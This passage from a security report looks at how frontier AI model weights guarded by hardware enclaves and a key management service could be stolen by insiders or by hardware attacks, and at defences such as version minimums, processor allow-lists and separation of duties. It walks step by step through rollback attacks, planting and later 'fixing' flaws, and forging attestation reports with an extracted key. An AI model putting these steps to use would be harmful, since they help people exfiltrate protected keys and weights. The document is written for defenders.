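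## How can an old, flawed version be used to get the key?

Honest engineers can write an enclave program, review it properly and log its release, and still leave a flaw that somebody finds months later. Fixing the flaw in a new version doesn't change the old version's hash or signature, and the hardware will still attest to the old version accurately. If the key release policy still accepts the old version, an insider who can choose what a server launches can carry out a rollback attack by starting that version, using the flaw to break into the enclave and taking the data key, D.

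A developer can stop such attacks by removing flawed versions from the policy, which covers both the processor's firmware and the enclave program. But someone has to decide how urgent each flaw is and how much checking its fix can skip, and an insider can exploit that decision.

### Launching last month's program

Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". Suppose version 7 of the hypothetical laboratory's loader mishandles a malformed network reply, and version 8 fixes the error.

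1. An operator who starts enclaves for the production service keeps a copy of version 7. The image contains no secrets, so nobody guards it closely.
2. After every server has moved to version 8, the operator starts version 7 on a host they control.
3. The hardware signs a correct measurement of version 7. The KMS releases D, either because nobody removed the old hash from the policy or because the policy names only the signer.
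4. The operator's host relays the enclave's messages, so the operator can send the malformed reply, run their own code inside the enclave and read D.

This operator didn't write, review, build or sign anything, and can't edit the policy. If 20 such operators can start enclaves on accepted machines, one forgotten version raises the number of insiders who might reach the weights from 15 to 35. The operators would still need to know about the flaw and have the skill to exploit it.

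An author could prepare this attack by planting the flaw in version 7, pretending to discover it a month later and fixing it in version 8. The current source code would then no longer contain the flaw, and colleagues might thank the author for the fix.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to remove a retired enclave's access to the KMS, with extra care if they retired it because of a security flaw. This is easy to forget when the KMS policy names a signer, because nobody has to edit the policy for a normal release. At 26 releases a year, such a policy would accept 52 old programs after two years if nobody edited it, and an insider could use the least secure one to get the key.

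### Version numbers at each layer

A security version number (SVN) rises when a release fixes a security flaw, and stays the same when a release only adds features. The verifier sets a minimum for each layer of the system. With v₁ to vₙ for the reported numbers and r₁ to rₙ for the required ones:

accept only if v₁ ≥ r₁ and v₂ ≥ r₂ and … and vₙ ≥ rₙ

A high version number in one layer can't make up for a low one in another, because an insider can attack whichever layer is out of date.

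| Technology | Version of the developer's program | Versions of the vendor's software |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | A number that the developer signs along with the measurement | Numbers for the processor's microcode and Intel's own enclaves |
| Intel TDX | None | Numbers for the microcode and the module that manages the virtual machines |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A number in an optional block that the developer signs | Numbers for the bootloader, SEV firmware and microcode |
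| NVIDIA GPUs | None | Version names for the driver and GPU firmware |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | None | None |

(Microcode is low-level code, loaded at start-up, that controls how the processor carries out instructions.)

In SGX, the developer's version number is signed but isn't part of the measurement. Someone with the signing key could therefore sign version 7 again with a higher number, so requiring a minimum version protects the weights from operators but not from signers.

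Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues (2022), in *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified*, explain that SGX's original attestation scheme used a signing key tied to the processor's firmware version. For its newer scheme, Intel publishes a signed list of version combinations and whether each is up to date. The developer decides whether to accept processors listed as out of date.

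NVIDIA publishes signed reference values for each driver and firmware release, and the verifier compares the GPU's report with them. An old driver can still match the values for its release, so the comparison shows that the driver is genuine but not that it is current. The developer has to add a minimum version as a separate rule.

Version numbers don't capture every fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from November and December 2025 that a verifier can recognise by one bit in the platform information. In one firmware package for Milan processors, the bootloader's version number didn't change. AMD considered the issue outside its threat model and offered the fix as an extra precaution. A developer who wants such a fix has to read each bulletin to find out what to require. The requirements also differ between processor families, since AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging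 Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) gives the version field one layout for Milan and Genoa and another for the newer Turin.

### How AMD ties a signing key to a version

Flawed firmware can report a false version number. In *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) showed that this was a serious problem on AMD's first EPYC server processors, known as Naples. They found a flaw in how the built-in security processor checked its firmware. AMD had released a fix, but the security processor would still install any older firmware that AMD had signed. The researchers used the flaw to extract the private attestation keys of three EPYC processors.

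Each key was valid for the lifetime of its processor, whatever firmware was installed. An attacker with one key could forge a report that appeared to come from a fully updated machine, even if the real machine had no memory encryption. AMD let customers set a minimum firmware version, but the attacker could replace the firmware that enforced it. AMD could in principle have revoked the key that verified the old firmware. The researchers examined ten firmware files from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done so.

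Buhren and colleagues proposed deriving the attestation key from the firmware version, so that a key stolen through old firmware would be useless for claiming a newer version. AMD introduced keys of this kind with SEV-SNP, in its third EPYC generation, Milan. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how the keys work. Each processor has a secret root seed, which it hashes repeatedly. If the highest possible version were 4, the seeds would be:

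s₄ = root seed

s₃ = H(s₄), s₂ = H(s₃), s₁ = H(s₂), s₀ = H(s₁)

Version 2 firmware receives s₂. It can calculate s₁ and s₀ by hashing, but can't calculate s₃, because nobody can reverse the hash. Actual version numbers go up to 255, and the processor repeats the process for the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the microcode. It then derives its attestation key from the result, and AMD issues a separate certificate for each combination of versions. If old firmware reports its version as 3, its signature won't match the certificate for version 3.

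AMD intends newer firmware to be able to calculate the older keys, so that an updated machine can produce a report for an earlier version. The machine's operator can make an update permanent with a "commit" command. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, this command prevents a return to an earlier committed version and updates the version that the machine reports. But the command comes from the host, so the developer can't assume that a dishonest operator has run it. The IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft format for reference values, records the installed and committed firmware versions separately. A KMS should check both, in case an operator passes the check with new firmware and then goes back to the old.

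This protection has failed on AMD's Milan processors. Shen and Qin rolled a processor back to early firmware and ran their own code on its security processor. This alone would have given them only the keys for the oldest version. But the processor didn't protect its permanent memory against writing, and they used this to recover the root seed without physical access. Anyone with the root seed can calculate the key for every version, including versions that AMD hasn't released yet.

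Shen and Qin report that Milan can't block the old bootloader, so whoever controls the machine can reinstall it. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first step as a legacy attack that isn't possible on firmware from 2021 onwards, but that is true only while the machine stays on newer firmware. AMD told Shen and Qin that the second step needed no action because it depended on the first. That is unconvincing for model weights, because an insider who runs a Milan server can carry out the first step at any time.

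Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, and the firmware-decryption flaw used in the first step doesn't affect the two later generations. A laboratory should exclude Milan from its key release policy, whatever version the processor reports. It should also accept reports only from a list of its own processors, because an insider could buy a processor and attack it at home. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) had already shown that someone with physical access to a processor could extract its secret and calculate all its version keys.

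### A list of hashes or a minimum number

A developer can retire old versions of its own program by deleting their hashes or by raising a minimum version number. Deleting a hash retires one exact program, so if version 8 introduces a flaw that version 7 didn't have, the developer can delete version 8's hash and return to version 7. Raising the minimum can't do this, because any minimum that excludes version 8 also excludes version 7, unless somebody signs version 7 again with a higher number.

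Raising the minimum version number retires every older version in one edit, whereas an administrator deleting hashes can miss one. But this depends on people classifying fixes correctly. If an author describes a security fix as a routine improvement, the number may not rise, and the flawed version will pass the same test as the repaired one.

For its own loader, the laboratory should use a list of at most two hashes, one for the current version and one for its replacement. An automatic check can raise an alarm if a third appears. Hashes are less practical for vendors' firmware, because it comes in many packages from different manufacturers, so minimum version numbers make more sense there. Shen and Qin describe the same trade-off inside the processor. AMD could derive its keys from the firmware's contents instead of its version number, which would stop altered firmware from obtaining a valid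 key. But AMD could then no longer issue several releases under one number or produce reports for earlier versions.

A developer on AWS that approves code by its signer cannot use a version number to block old, flawed versions. It can instead block each flawed version by its hash, or start signing with a new certificate and stop accepting the old one.

### One flaw, four dates

Suppose an engineer finds the flaw on day 0, after the laboratory has used version 7 for 60 days. The laboratory finishes version 8 on day 4 and stops accepting version 7 on day 10. On day 40, it retires the old keys by encrypting the weights under a new data key, D′, and disabling the KMS key that protected D.

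| Interval | Versions the KMS accepts | Who could obtain the key or use a stolen one |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 0 | 7 | Anyone who already knew of the flaw and controls a host |
| Day 0 to day 4 | 7 | The same people, and anyone told about the flaw who controls a host |
| Day 4 to day 10 | 7 and 8 | The same people, and operators who compare the two versions and work out what the fix changed |
| Day 10 to day 40 | 8 | Anyone who controls a host still running version 7, and anyone who took D earlier and can copy the encrypted weights |
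| After day 40 | 8 | Anyone who took both D and the encrypted weights earlier |

The KMS checks an enclave only when the enclave requests the key, so raising the minimum version doesn't affect an enclave that has already loaded the weights. A dishonest operator could disconnect a server running version 7 from the network, keep it switched on and attack it later. The laboratory therefore has to account for every server running the old version and shut it down, and somebody other than the server's operator should confirm this.

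Once D may have leaked, the laboratory has to encrypt the weights again. Changing only the KMS key isn't enough, because D would still decrypt the old file. An enclave running version 8 should decrypt the weights, encrypt them under D′ and write a new file. At one gigabyte a second, a one-terabyte model would take:

10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes

Finding and deleting every old copy will take longer. The laboratory must also raise the minimum version before it creates D′. Otherwise, an insider could use version 7 to get the new key as well.

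The KMS log will show whether somebody launched version 7 unexpectedly, but it can't show that D is safe, because an operator could have attacked an ordinary production server, whose key request would look normal. Since re-encrypting the file takes minutes, the laboratory should do it after any flaw that could have exposed D, without waiting for evidence of theft. In this example, it could have retired the old keys on day 11 instead of day 40.

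### Raising the minimum too early or too late

A fix released before anyone has reviewed it could contain a leak, but operators can keep exploiting the known flaw while the laboratory waits for a review. If the loader is short, review need not delay a fix for long. At a careful 50 lines an hour, one person can read a fix that changes 40 lines in 48 minutes, and several people can read it at the same time. The laboratory can also deploy fixes to the serving engine quickly if the engine runs in a separate enclave that never receives D.

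Raising the minimum for the loader shouldn't stop the service either. Servers that have already loaded the weights continue to work, and one that crashes can load version 8. The main danger is a serious fault in version 8, because the usual remedy is to go back to the previous version, which the KMS now refuses. Running version 8 on a tenth of the servers for a day before raising the minimum would catch many such faults.

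Firmware is harder, because a server with old firmware can't load the model after the minimum rises. Suppose the laboratory has 500 servers and can update 50 a day. If it raises the firmware minimum on the first day, a power cut that evening could leave it with only 50 working servers. Waiting ten days avoids this but leaves the flaw usable on the servers it hasn't yet updated.

Developers also depend on the vendor's timetable for fixing and disclosing flaws. Google researchers found that AMD's processors didn't properly check the signatures on microcode, so someone with administrator rights on the host could load malicious microcode and defeat the protection of an enclave. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4* (2025), Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, AMD fixed it on 17 December, and the details stayed private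 until 3 February 2025 to give customers time to update. During those 131 days, anyone who knew about the flaw could have used it against customers who were unaware of it.

AMD published the minimum versions in its bulletin of 3 February. For SEV firmware, a verifier should require at least version number 24 on Milan and 23 on Genoa. An operator had to install a new BIOS (the software that starts the machine) and reboot before the server could prove that it had the fix. A KMS that required these numbers in December would have refused every server still waiting for its manufacturer's BIOS. AMD added its newest processor design, Zen 5, to the list of affected products only on 7 April, and planned to release the server fix that month.

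If a firmware flaw is serious, the laboratory could immediately raise the minimum firmware version for its most dangerous model and run that model only on servers that already have the fix. It could raise the minimum for less capable models once most servers have the new firmware.

### False emergencies

Whoever declares an emergency can shorten the review of a fix or the delay before the KMS accepts it. An insider could report a severe flaw that doesn't exist, exaggerate a minor one, or reveal one they planted earlier, and then supply a "fix" that leaks D. Developers have good reasons to tell only a few people about an unfixed flaw, as AMD and Google did, so a reviewer who asks for details may accept being told that they are confidential.

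An insider can also benefit from a delay in raising the minimum version. A manager who wants version 7 to remain usable can argue that raising the minimum would endanger the service, which may sound like the most responsible position. After a failed update, an administrator could also lower the minimum, saying it is only for an hour, and launch the old version during that time.

The laboratory can make both kinds of abuse harder by setting stricter rules for adding access than for removing it. One authorised engineer, acting alone, should be able to withdraw a version. Accepting new code or lowering the minimum version should always require review by people who know what the flaw is, even in an emergency. If nobody can review a fix in time, the laboratory can switch the model off until somebody does.

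An emergency can still justify a shorter delay. If the log normally imposes a 72-hour wait, the laboratory could reduce it to four hours once two outside auditors have read the change and rebuilt the program. The auditors normally need only the power to object, but here both should have to approve. The rebuild has to work on the first attempt, which is a good reason to make builds reproducible beforehand.

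The emergency approval should expire automatically after, say, 14 days unless the new version has passed the full review. Expiry won't recover a key that has already leaked, but it prevents a hurried exception from becoming permanent. The laboratory should also track how many emergencies each person declares. If one engineer declares four in a year and nobody else declares any, the laboratory should check whether the flaws were real.

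## How much trust passes to chip vendors and cloud providers?

Code review, rebuilds, logs and version rules all depend on the attestation document being true. The KMS can't inspect the server directly, so it accepts a measurement because a key in the hardware signed it, and accepts that key because AMD, Intel, NVIDIA or AWS has certified it. Anyone who can misuse those signatures may be able to get the data key, D, without changing the developer's code or policy.

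Employees of these companies could do that, though no case seems to be public. Physical access to a server is a better-documented danger. In 2025, researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel processors using equipment that cost under $1,000. A developer can reduce this risk by accepting only its own machines and guarding them, but it has no comparable defence against a vendor that signs malicious firmware.

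### Four chains of signatures

All of a company's attestations get their authority from its attestation root key. The company uses this key to sign other keys, and a chain of signatures leads from one of those to the key that signs a machine's report. The KMS stores the public half of the root key and checks each signature in the chain.

AMD's chain is the simplest. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), AMD keeps its root key in hardware security modules and uses it only to sign one intermediate key for each processor family. The intermediate key signs a certificate for each chip's attestation key, which signs the report. Shen and Qin add that a cloud provider can load its own key onto the chip and sign reports with that instead.

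On Intel processors, the hardware produces a report that only software on the same machine can check. The quoting enclave, which Intel wrote, checks this report and signs it so that remote parties can verify it. A second Intel enclave certifies the quoting enclave's key with a key unique to the processor, and Intel certifies the processor's key under its root. Both SGX and TDX depend on that second enclave.

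An NVIDIA GPU has its own device key and a certificate that leads to NVIDIA's root. A server that runs a large model in an enclave therefore needs two valid certificate chains, one for the processor and one for the GPU.

AWS signs Nitro attestation documents itself, and Arko and Asad point out that the documents' authority comes from AWS, not from a processor manufacturer. AWS also designs the Nitro hardware, writes the hypervisor, guards the buildings and often runs the KMS. Nitro can protect weights from the developer's own administrators, but the developer has to trust AWS for almost everything else.

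### What an employee at each link could do

| Position | What a malicious or coerced employee could do |
|---|---|
| Certificate signer | Certify a key that no chip contains, then sign reports about machines that don't exist |
| Keeper of chip secrets | Derive a real chip's attestation key without touching the chip |
| Firmware signer | Sign firmware that copies an enclave's memory out or reports a false measurement |
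| Chip designer | Leave a weakness in the hardware that no update can remove |
| Operator of a verification service | Make the service approve evidence that it should reject |
| Cloud hypervisor engineer | On Nitro, install a hypervisor that reads an enclave's memory |

Some vendors may have no one who keeps chip secrets. AMD, however, can issue a certificate for a new firmware version without contacting the chip, which suggests that it keeps each chip's secrets or something equivalent. These companies presumably require several people for their most sensitive signatures, but they publish little about how they divide the work.

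A customer would struggle to notice malicious firmware with a genuine signature, because AMD's attestation keys depend on the firmware's version number, not its contents. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could plant a flaw in a vendor's source code or tamper with hardware before it reaches the data centre. If a government ordered a vendor to sign something, the vendor's internal checks wouldn't help, because management would approve the signature.

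A developer can avoid trusting an outside verification service. Ménétrey and colleagues explain that Intel's newer scheme lets customers check evidence on their own servers instead of sending it to Intel. On Azure, however, anyone who controlled the signing of Microsoft's attestation tokens could satisfy a customer's release policy.

### EntrySign

EntrySign, an AMD microcode flaw that Google disclosed in February 2025, let outsiders sign microcode, which only AMD's signers should have been able to do.

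An AMD processor is supposed to install new microcode only if AMD has signed it. Signature schemes normally sign a file's hash, but AMD used an algorithm called AES-CMAC instead of a hash function. Anyone who knows the AES-CMAC key can make two files that give the same result. TechSpot reports that the key was a published example from the US standards body NIST, and that AMD had used it since the first Zen processors. Google's researchers could therefore produce microcode that the processor accepted as AMD's.

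Their demonstration, described in an advisory on Openwall (2025), made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. It also marked the number as invalid so that properly written software wouldn't use it. The attack required only administrator rights on the host, and an enclave is supposed to withstand an attacker who has those rights.

A basic mistake in AMD's signature check went undetected through several generations of processors. Rizzo, Janke and colleagues, who found it, said it affected every AMD processor from Zen to Zen 4, and *EntrySign* (Nspace and spq, 2025) extended the range to Zen 5. AMD has fixed the flaw, which could be exploited without an insider at AMD.

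### Reading secrets between the processor and its memory

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 use an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and a memory module. Server enclaves encrypt their memory, but writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone watching the traffic may be able to work out secrets from the repetitions.

| Attack | Equipment | Products affected | Vendor's response |
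|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Intel SGX on the same processors; AMD SEV-SNP | Out of scope; Intel points to an optional protection on newer chips |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Out of scope |

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts and believe a hobbyist could do the same. On a fully updated Intel machine, they extracted the processor's certification key, which let them sign any SGX or TDX report they liked. According to a 2026 forum overview, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the attack took about 15 minutes, and a forged report with nonsensical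 measurements still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

The result for AMD was narrower. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from a program running inside an AMD confidential virtual machine, but not AMD's own attestation key. This is still serious for model weights because D, like those signing keys, is a secret that the enclave holds in memory.

The researchers passed NVIDIA's attestation without extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU. They presented a genuine GPU report from another computer alongside a forged Intel one, and ran AI workloads with no enclave protection. A GPU's report shows only that a genuine GPU is running in confidential mode somewhere. The verifier relies on the processor's enclave to confirm that the enclave is using that GPU, and a forged processor report makes that confirmation worthless.

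Intel said its memory encryption was never meant to stop attackers with physical access, and it didn't plan to assign WireTap or Battering RAM an official vulnerability number. It kept to that position for the newer processors in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, and it gave the same answer to attacks like Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

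Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption. The weakness comes from a design choice. Intel's early SGX processors could detect physical tampering with enclave memory but protected at most 128 megabytes of it, according to Ménétrey and colleagues. The server version supports up to 512 gigabytes but can't detect such tampering. A developer can't go back to the older design, because a large model won't fit in the memory it protects.

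Intel and AMD offer partial protections. Intel says an optional integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors helps against attacks that redirect memory addresses, such as Battering RAM, but doesn't say the same of attacks that only monitor memory traffic. AMD's current firmware checks for redirected addresses at start-up, but according to Shen and Qin, Battering RAM evades this check because it starts redirecting later.

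When TEE.fail appeared, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside research. But RAND's SL4 requires the enclave itself to withstand physical attack, and these processors can't. Until new hardware can, that protection has to come from the building's physical security.

### How an extracted key imitates approved code

Suppose an outsider has extracted the attestation key of a genuine processor, and the hypothetical laboratory's KMS accepts any processor of that model.

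1. The outsider creates a temporary public key, p, on an ordinary computer and keeps the private key, s.
2. They write a report that contains p and m, the measurement of the laboratory's approved loader. The measurement isn't secret, and the transparency log may even publish it.
3. They sign the report with the extracted key and send it to the KMS.
4. The KMS checks the signatures up to the vendor's root, finds m in its policy and returns Enc(p, D).
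5. The outsider recovers D with s. No enclave has run at any point.

The laboratory's other safeguards don't trigger, because reviewers approved the loader, independent rebuilds confirmed m, the log contains it, and the extracted key came from a fully updated machine. No author, signer or policy administrator took part.

The outsider still needs a network route to the KMS, any credentials it requires, and a copy of the encrypted weights. An employee who runs the servers may already have all three. That employee could buy a used server, extract its key at home and get D without opening any machine at work. The attack would be harder against Nitro, because anyone can buy a Xeon processor but AWS generally keeps its Nitro hardware in its own data centres.

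The danger is greatest when the model runs on a customer's premises, as Gemini can, because the customer controls the building. A developer that has any serious doubt about the customer shouldn't put its most valuable weights there on current hardware.

### Attacks from 2026 that need no physical access

Physical security doesn't protect an enclave from a host that attacks through software. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) describe Fabricked, an attack in which a malicious host misconfigures the connections inside an AMD processor while the machine starts. The host can then read and write an enclave's memory and forge attestation reports. According to Tom's Hardware, the attack works every time and requires neither physical access nor code running inside the victim's virtual machine.

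Two related attacks also target AMD's security processor. *BreakFAST* (2026) causes it to make privileged changes for the attacker, and *Staleus* (2026) gives the host read and write access to a virtual machine that has passed attestation. A fourth attack, StackWarp, lets a host corrupt part of a running program's state. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* announced mitigations for it.

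Shen and Qin report that AMD has issued updates with higher version numbers for Fabricked and StackWarp, so a developer can refuse machines that lack them. This series of papers concentrates on AMD, but that doesn't prove Intel's processors are safer. These flaws matter to a developer that rents servers because they temporarily give the cloud provider's administrators back the access that the enclave had removed.

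### Does evidence from two vendors help?

It depends on whether an attacker must defeat both vendors' protections or only one. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that someone breaks each vendor's protection in a given year, and assume for now that the two breaks are independent.

If the attacker needs both: p₁ × p₂

If either is enough: p₁ + p₂ − p₁ × p₂

If each vendor independently has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised, adding a second vendor cuts the laboratory's risk from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent when an attacker must compromise both, but raises it to 1.99 per cent when compromising either one is enough.

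Using two chip vendors works well for build records, because an attacker has to corrupt both builds. Weights are harder to protect this way, because any machine that decrypts them has the whole model. If a laboratory runs its model on both Intel and AMD servers, a flaw in either can expose the weights. The same is true when it uses an Intel processor with an NVIDIA GPU, since both handle the decrypted weights.

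The laboratory could split D between two KMS enclaves from different vendors, so that breaking into one of them reveals nothing useful. But a forged report from an inference server could make both release their halves. The enclaves should also require a second kind of evidence, such as the cloud provider's signed statement that the server is in one of its data centres. An outsider with an extracted Intel key would then also need the provider's signature. Chuang and colleagues say several enclave services began moving to this kind of location check after TEE.fail.

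Intel's and AMD's failures aren't really independent, since TEE.fail affected both. Pairing a chip vendor's signature with a cloud provider's is better than pairing it with another chip vendor's, because extracting a key from a processor doesn't help anyone forge the cloud provider's signature.

### Listing the developer's own machines

A list of permitted processors is probably the most useful technical response to extracted keys. The laboratory's KMS would accept only its 500 servers and reject a key extracted from a processor bought second-hand. It would also reject a false device key from a vendor's employee, unless the employee copied the identity of a listed machine. Intel recommends a form of this and says that owners can identify their platforms by the certificates they hold. AMD's reports can include an identifier unique to each chip.

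The list of approved processors needs the same protection as the key release policy, because anyone who can add a processor to it can add one whose key they have extracted. The laboratory also has to remove a server from the list before selling, scrapping or returning it, because the attestation key stays in the chip. On rented AMD servers that sign attestation reports with the cloud provider's key, the certificate identifies the provider instead of the chip, so the customer may have to rely on the provider's records to identify the chip.

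Someone who extracts a key from a listed server can still imitate that server. The KMS can make this harder by accepting requests only from the data centre's network, and it can log which processor made each request. If the log shows a request for D from processor 212, but the server with that processor didn't restart, the laboratory should assume that someone has that processor's key.

### Open designs and outside audits

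Publishing firmware helps outsiders find flaws. Google and AMD audited AMD's security-processor firmware before the first release of SEV-SNP and found several vulnerabilities. AMD published part of the source code in 2023, and the security researcher Tom Dohrmann then found more vulnerabilities, including typing errors and missing input checks. In the EntrySign case, an outsider who could read the signature check would probably have recognised the example key.

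Caliptra, a project that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched in 2022, goes further by publishing a hardware design as well as firmware. Chip makers can build this small block into their processors to measure firmware at start-up and give the chip an identity. It records hashes of the firmware, so a verifier can refuse a signed program whose hash it doesn't recognise. A version number alone doesn't allow this, so the hashes would give better protection against a dishonest firmware signer.

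But an open design can't show that the factory followed it, and the vendor still certifies each chip's key. Caliptra also doesn't encrypt main memory, so it would not have stopped TEE.fail.

AWS keeps most of Nitro closed and offers an outside audit instead. In 2023, the security consultancy NCC Group reviewed AWS's claims about Nitro, including the claim that AWS employees cannot log in to the hosts or read customers' data on them. NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would undermine those claims. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite the review as third-party verification and note that AWS repeats the guarantee in its service terms.

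The audit is good evidence that AWS took the risk from its own insiders seriously when it designed Nitro, but weaker evidence about the hosts AWS runs today, because a design review can't show what has been installed since. A laboratory with enough bargaining power should ask for a recurring audit that compares the software on randomly chosen hosts with the reviewed version and also covers the people and keys behind Nitro's attestation root.

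According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND also recommends that developers aiming for SL5 employ experts to look for unknown flaws in the components that protect their weights. This is expensive, but Google's discovery of EntrySign shows that a large customer can find flaws that a vendor has missed.

### Guarding the servers

The cloud provider often both operates the hypervisor and owns the building, which Asad and colleagues point out is awkward for the usual threat model. AMD's design treats the provider as an adversary when it operates the hypervisor but trusts it completely as the building's owner, even though the same company may employ both the administrator and the technician.

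The laboratory should therefore ask who can open a server, not just who can log in to it. At its own site, it can keep the servers in locked cages, forbid anyone from working alone on an open server, and record every opening. If a server goes offline unexpectedly, the KMS can be set to withhold keys from it until two people have inspected its memory slots. New memory modules and motherboards also need inspection, because an attacker could tamper with them before delivery. In a rented data centre, the laboratory can only write these rules into the contract and check that the provider follows them.

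These measures are old-fashioned and fairly cheap. They also work against unpublished attacks that require someone to touch the machine.

### Vendor staff, the developer's own staff and shared failures

Vendors' employees are probably a smaller risk to any one laboratory than its own employees are. To steal the weights, a firmware signer at AMD would have to get malicious firmware onto the right server, or forge a report and reach the KMS, and then find the encrypted file. A policy administrator at the laboratory may be able to do everything from one desk. Vendors also have a strong reason to watch their signers, because a vendor that customers caught signing malicious firmware could lose much of its business.

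The laboratory already placed most of this trust in these companies before it used enclaves. Its weights sat unencrypted in the memory of Intel and AMD servers, often under a cloud provider's hypervisor, and a malicious chip or hypervisor could have copied them. The new risk is that the attestation keys became useful to a weight thief when the KMS started releasing D based on signatures made with them.

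The opposing case is about how many laboratories one failure can reach. Asad and colleagues write that AMD's technology "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one". Suppose ten laboratories each have a 2 per cent chance of losing their weights in a year. On average, 0.2 laboratories a year lose them, whether the causes are separate or shared. If each laboratory's risk comes from its own staff, independently of the others, the chance that all ten lose their weights in the same year is

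0.02¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁷

If the whole risk comes from one vendor's flaw that exposes all of them, the chance is 2 per cent.

A flaw shared by several laboratories is also more useful to a thief, so a government trying to steal weights may spend far more on finding one than on recruiting an employee at a single laboratory. The laboratories can't fix the flaw themselves and, as with EntrySign, may not learn of it for months.

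I would spend a single laboratory's next security budget on guarding against its own policy administrators and physically securing its servers before guarding against staff at AMD or AWS. A government concerned with the whole industry should worry more about a flaw that many laboratories share. A vendor may need months to deliver a fix, so a laboratory should be able to disconnect its KMS and shut down its most dangerous model within minutes.

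## How should duties be divided and people vetted?

A policy administrator at the hypothetical laboratory may be able to steal the weights alone. The laboratory can prevent this by dividing the work so that any theft requires more than one person, and it can vet the people who keep some of the power. Dividing the work is more dependable, because vetting has a poor record of identifying spies in advance.

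Separation of duties means giving the steps of a task to different people so that no one person can complete a harmful action. The US standards body NIST, in its security control catalogue SP 800-53, asks organisations to document which duties need separating and to set system permissions to match. People who administer access shouldn't also administer the audit records. Dual authorisation, in which two people must approve the same command, gives less protection on its own, because two engineers on the same team can get used to approving whatever the other asks for.

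### Duties that one person must not combine

Six roles lie between the source code and the decrypted weights: author, reviewer, builder, signer, policy administrator and launcher (the person who starts the enclave on a host).

The matrix shows what one person could do if they held two of these duties. It assumes that changing the key release policy requires two administrators, because an administrator who could change it alone wouldn't need a second duty. It also assumes that busy colleagues approve requests that look routine.

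| | Reviewer | Builder | Signer | Policy administrator | Launcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Approves their own leak | Compiles source that nobody reviewed | Signs a program that nobody reviewed | Proposes the hash of their own leaking program | Plants a flaw, then exploits it from the host |
| Reviewer | | Approves a malicious build script, then runs it | Needs an accomplice | Needs an accomplice | Notices a flaw, keeps quiet and exploits it |
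| Builder | | | Alters the binary and signs it | Alters the binary and proposes its hash | Needs an accomplice |
| Signer | | | | Supplies both the signature and the hash | Signs a leaking program and runs it where nobody looks |
| Policy administrator | | | | | Proposes an old, flawed version as a fallback, then attacks it |

Twelve of the fifteen pairs open an exfiltration path. The launcher appears in four of them because the host carries all the enclave's traffic. Someone who controls the host can pick up a leaked 32-byte key there without sending it past the network's monitoring. Many software companies deliberately have the same engineers write and run a service, so a laboratory's staff would probably resist separating the code's writers from its launcher more than any other separation.

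A small team could tolerate one person holding both duties in any of the remaining three pairs. One person could review and sign, and another could build and launch. Adding an author and two policy administrators makes five people for all six duties, although the laboratory would need more to cover holidays and illness.

Authors and reviewers can swap roles between changes, as long as nobody approves their own work. Signers and policy administrators hold standing credentials, so their roles have to stay permanently separate.

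### How NVIDIA divides the duties between companies

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* gives a reference design for a model that runs on a customer's premises. The design specifies what each of seven parties controls and what that party must not have.

| Party | Controls | Must not have |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, enclave image, key release policy | Access to the customer's systems, stored data or logs |
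| Customer | Who may use the service, and what happens to the data | Plaintext weights or model keys |
| Platform operator | Servers, firmware, network and the launch of the enclave | Plaintext weights, model keys or decrypted memory |
| Supplier of the enclave software | Start-up, attestation and measurement tools | Production keys, unless it runs the key service |
| Application developer | The gateway and user interface | Plaintext weights or model keys |
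| Key-release authority | Reference values, verifier and KMS settings | Administration of the servers, by default |
| End user | Their own inputs | Administrative control or the model's internals |

The design keeps the key-release authority away from the servers, which separates the policy administrator from the launcher. But the author, reviewer, builder and signer may all work for the model provider, and NVIDIA doesn't say how the provider should separate those roles. The design also lists the key release policy as a responsibility of both the model provider and the key-release authority. In NVIDIA's version for Kubernetes, software that manages large groups of servers, the provider controls the "approved measurements" and the authority controls the reference values, which should be the same list. A developer adopting the design has to settle who makes the final decision, then apply the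 duty matrix to its own staff.

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) describes a rule under which nobody in a company has standing access to critical production systems. An employee who needs access must ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. Anthropic recommended this for every system used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models, and said even small laboratories could manage it.

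Requiring a second person's approval is a good defence against a stolen account, because the thief also has to deceive that person. It is weaker against an insider who can choose which coworker approves. The laboratory should specify which duty the approver must hold, and rotate approvers so that the same two people don't always work together. NIST also suggests rotation as a precaution against collusion.

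### Combinations that the access list doesn't show

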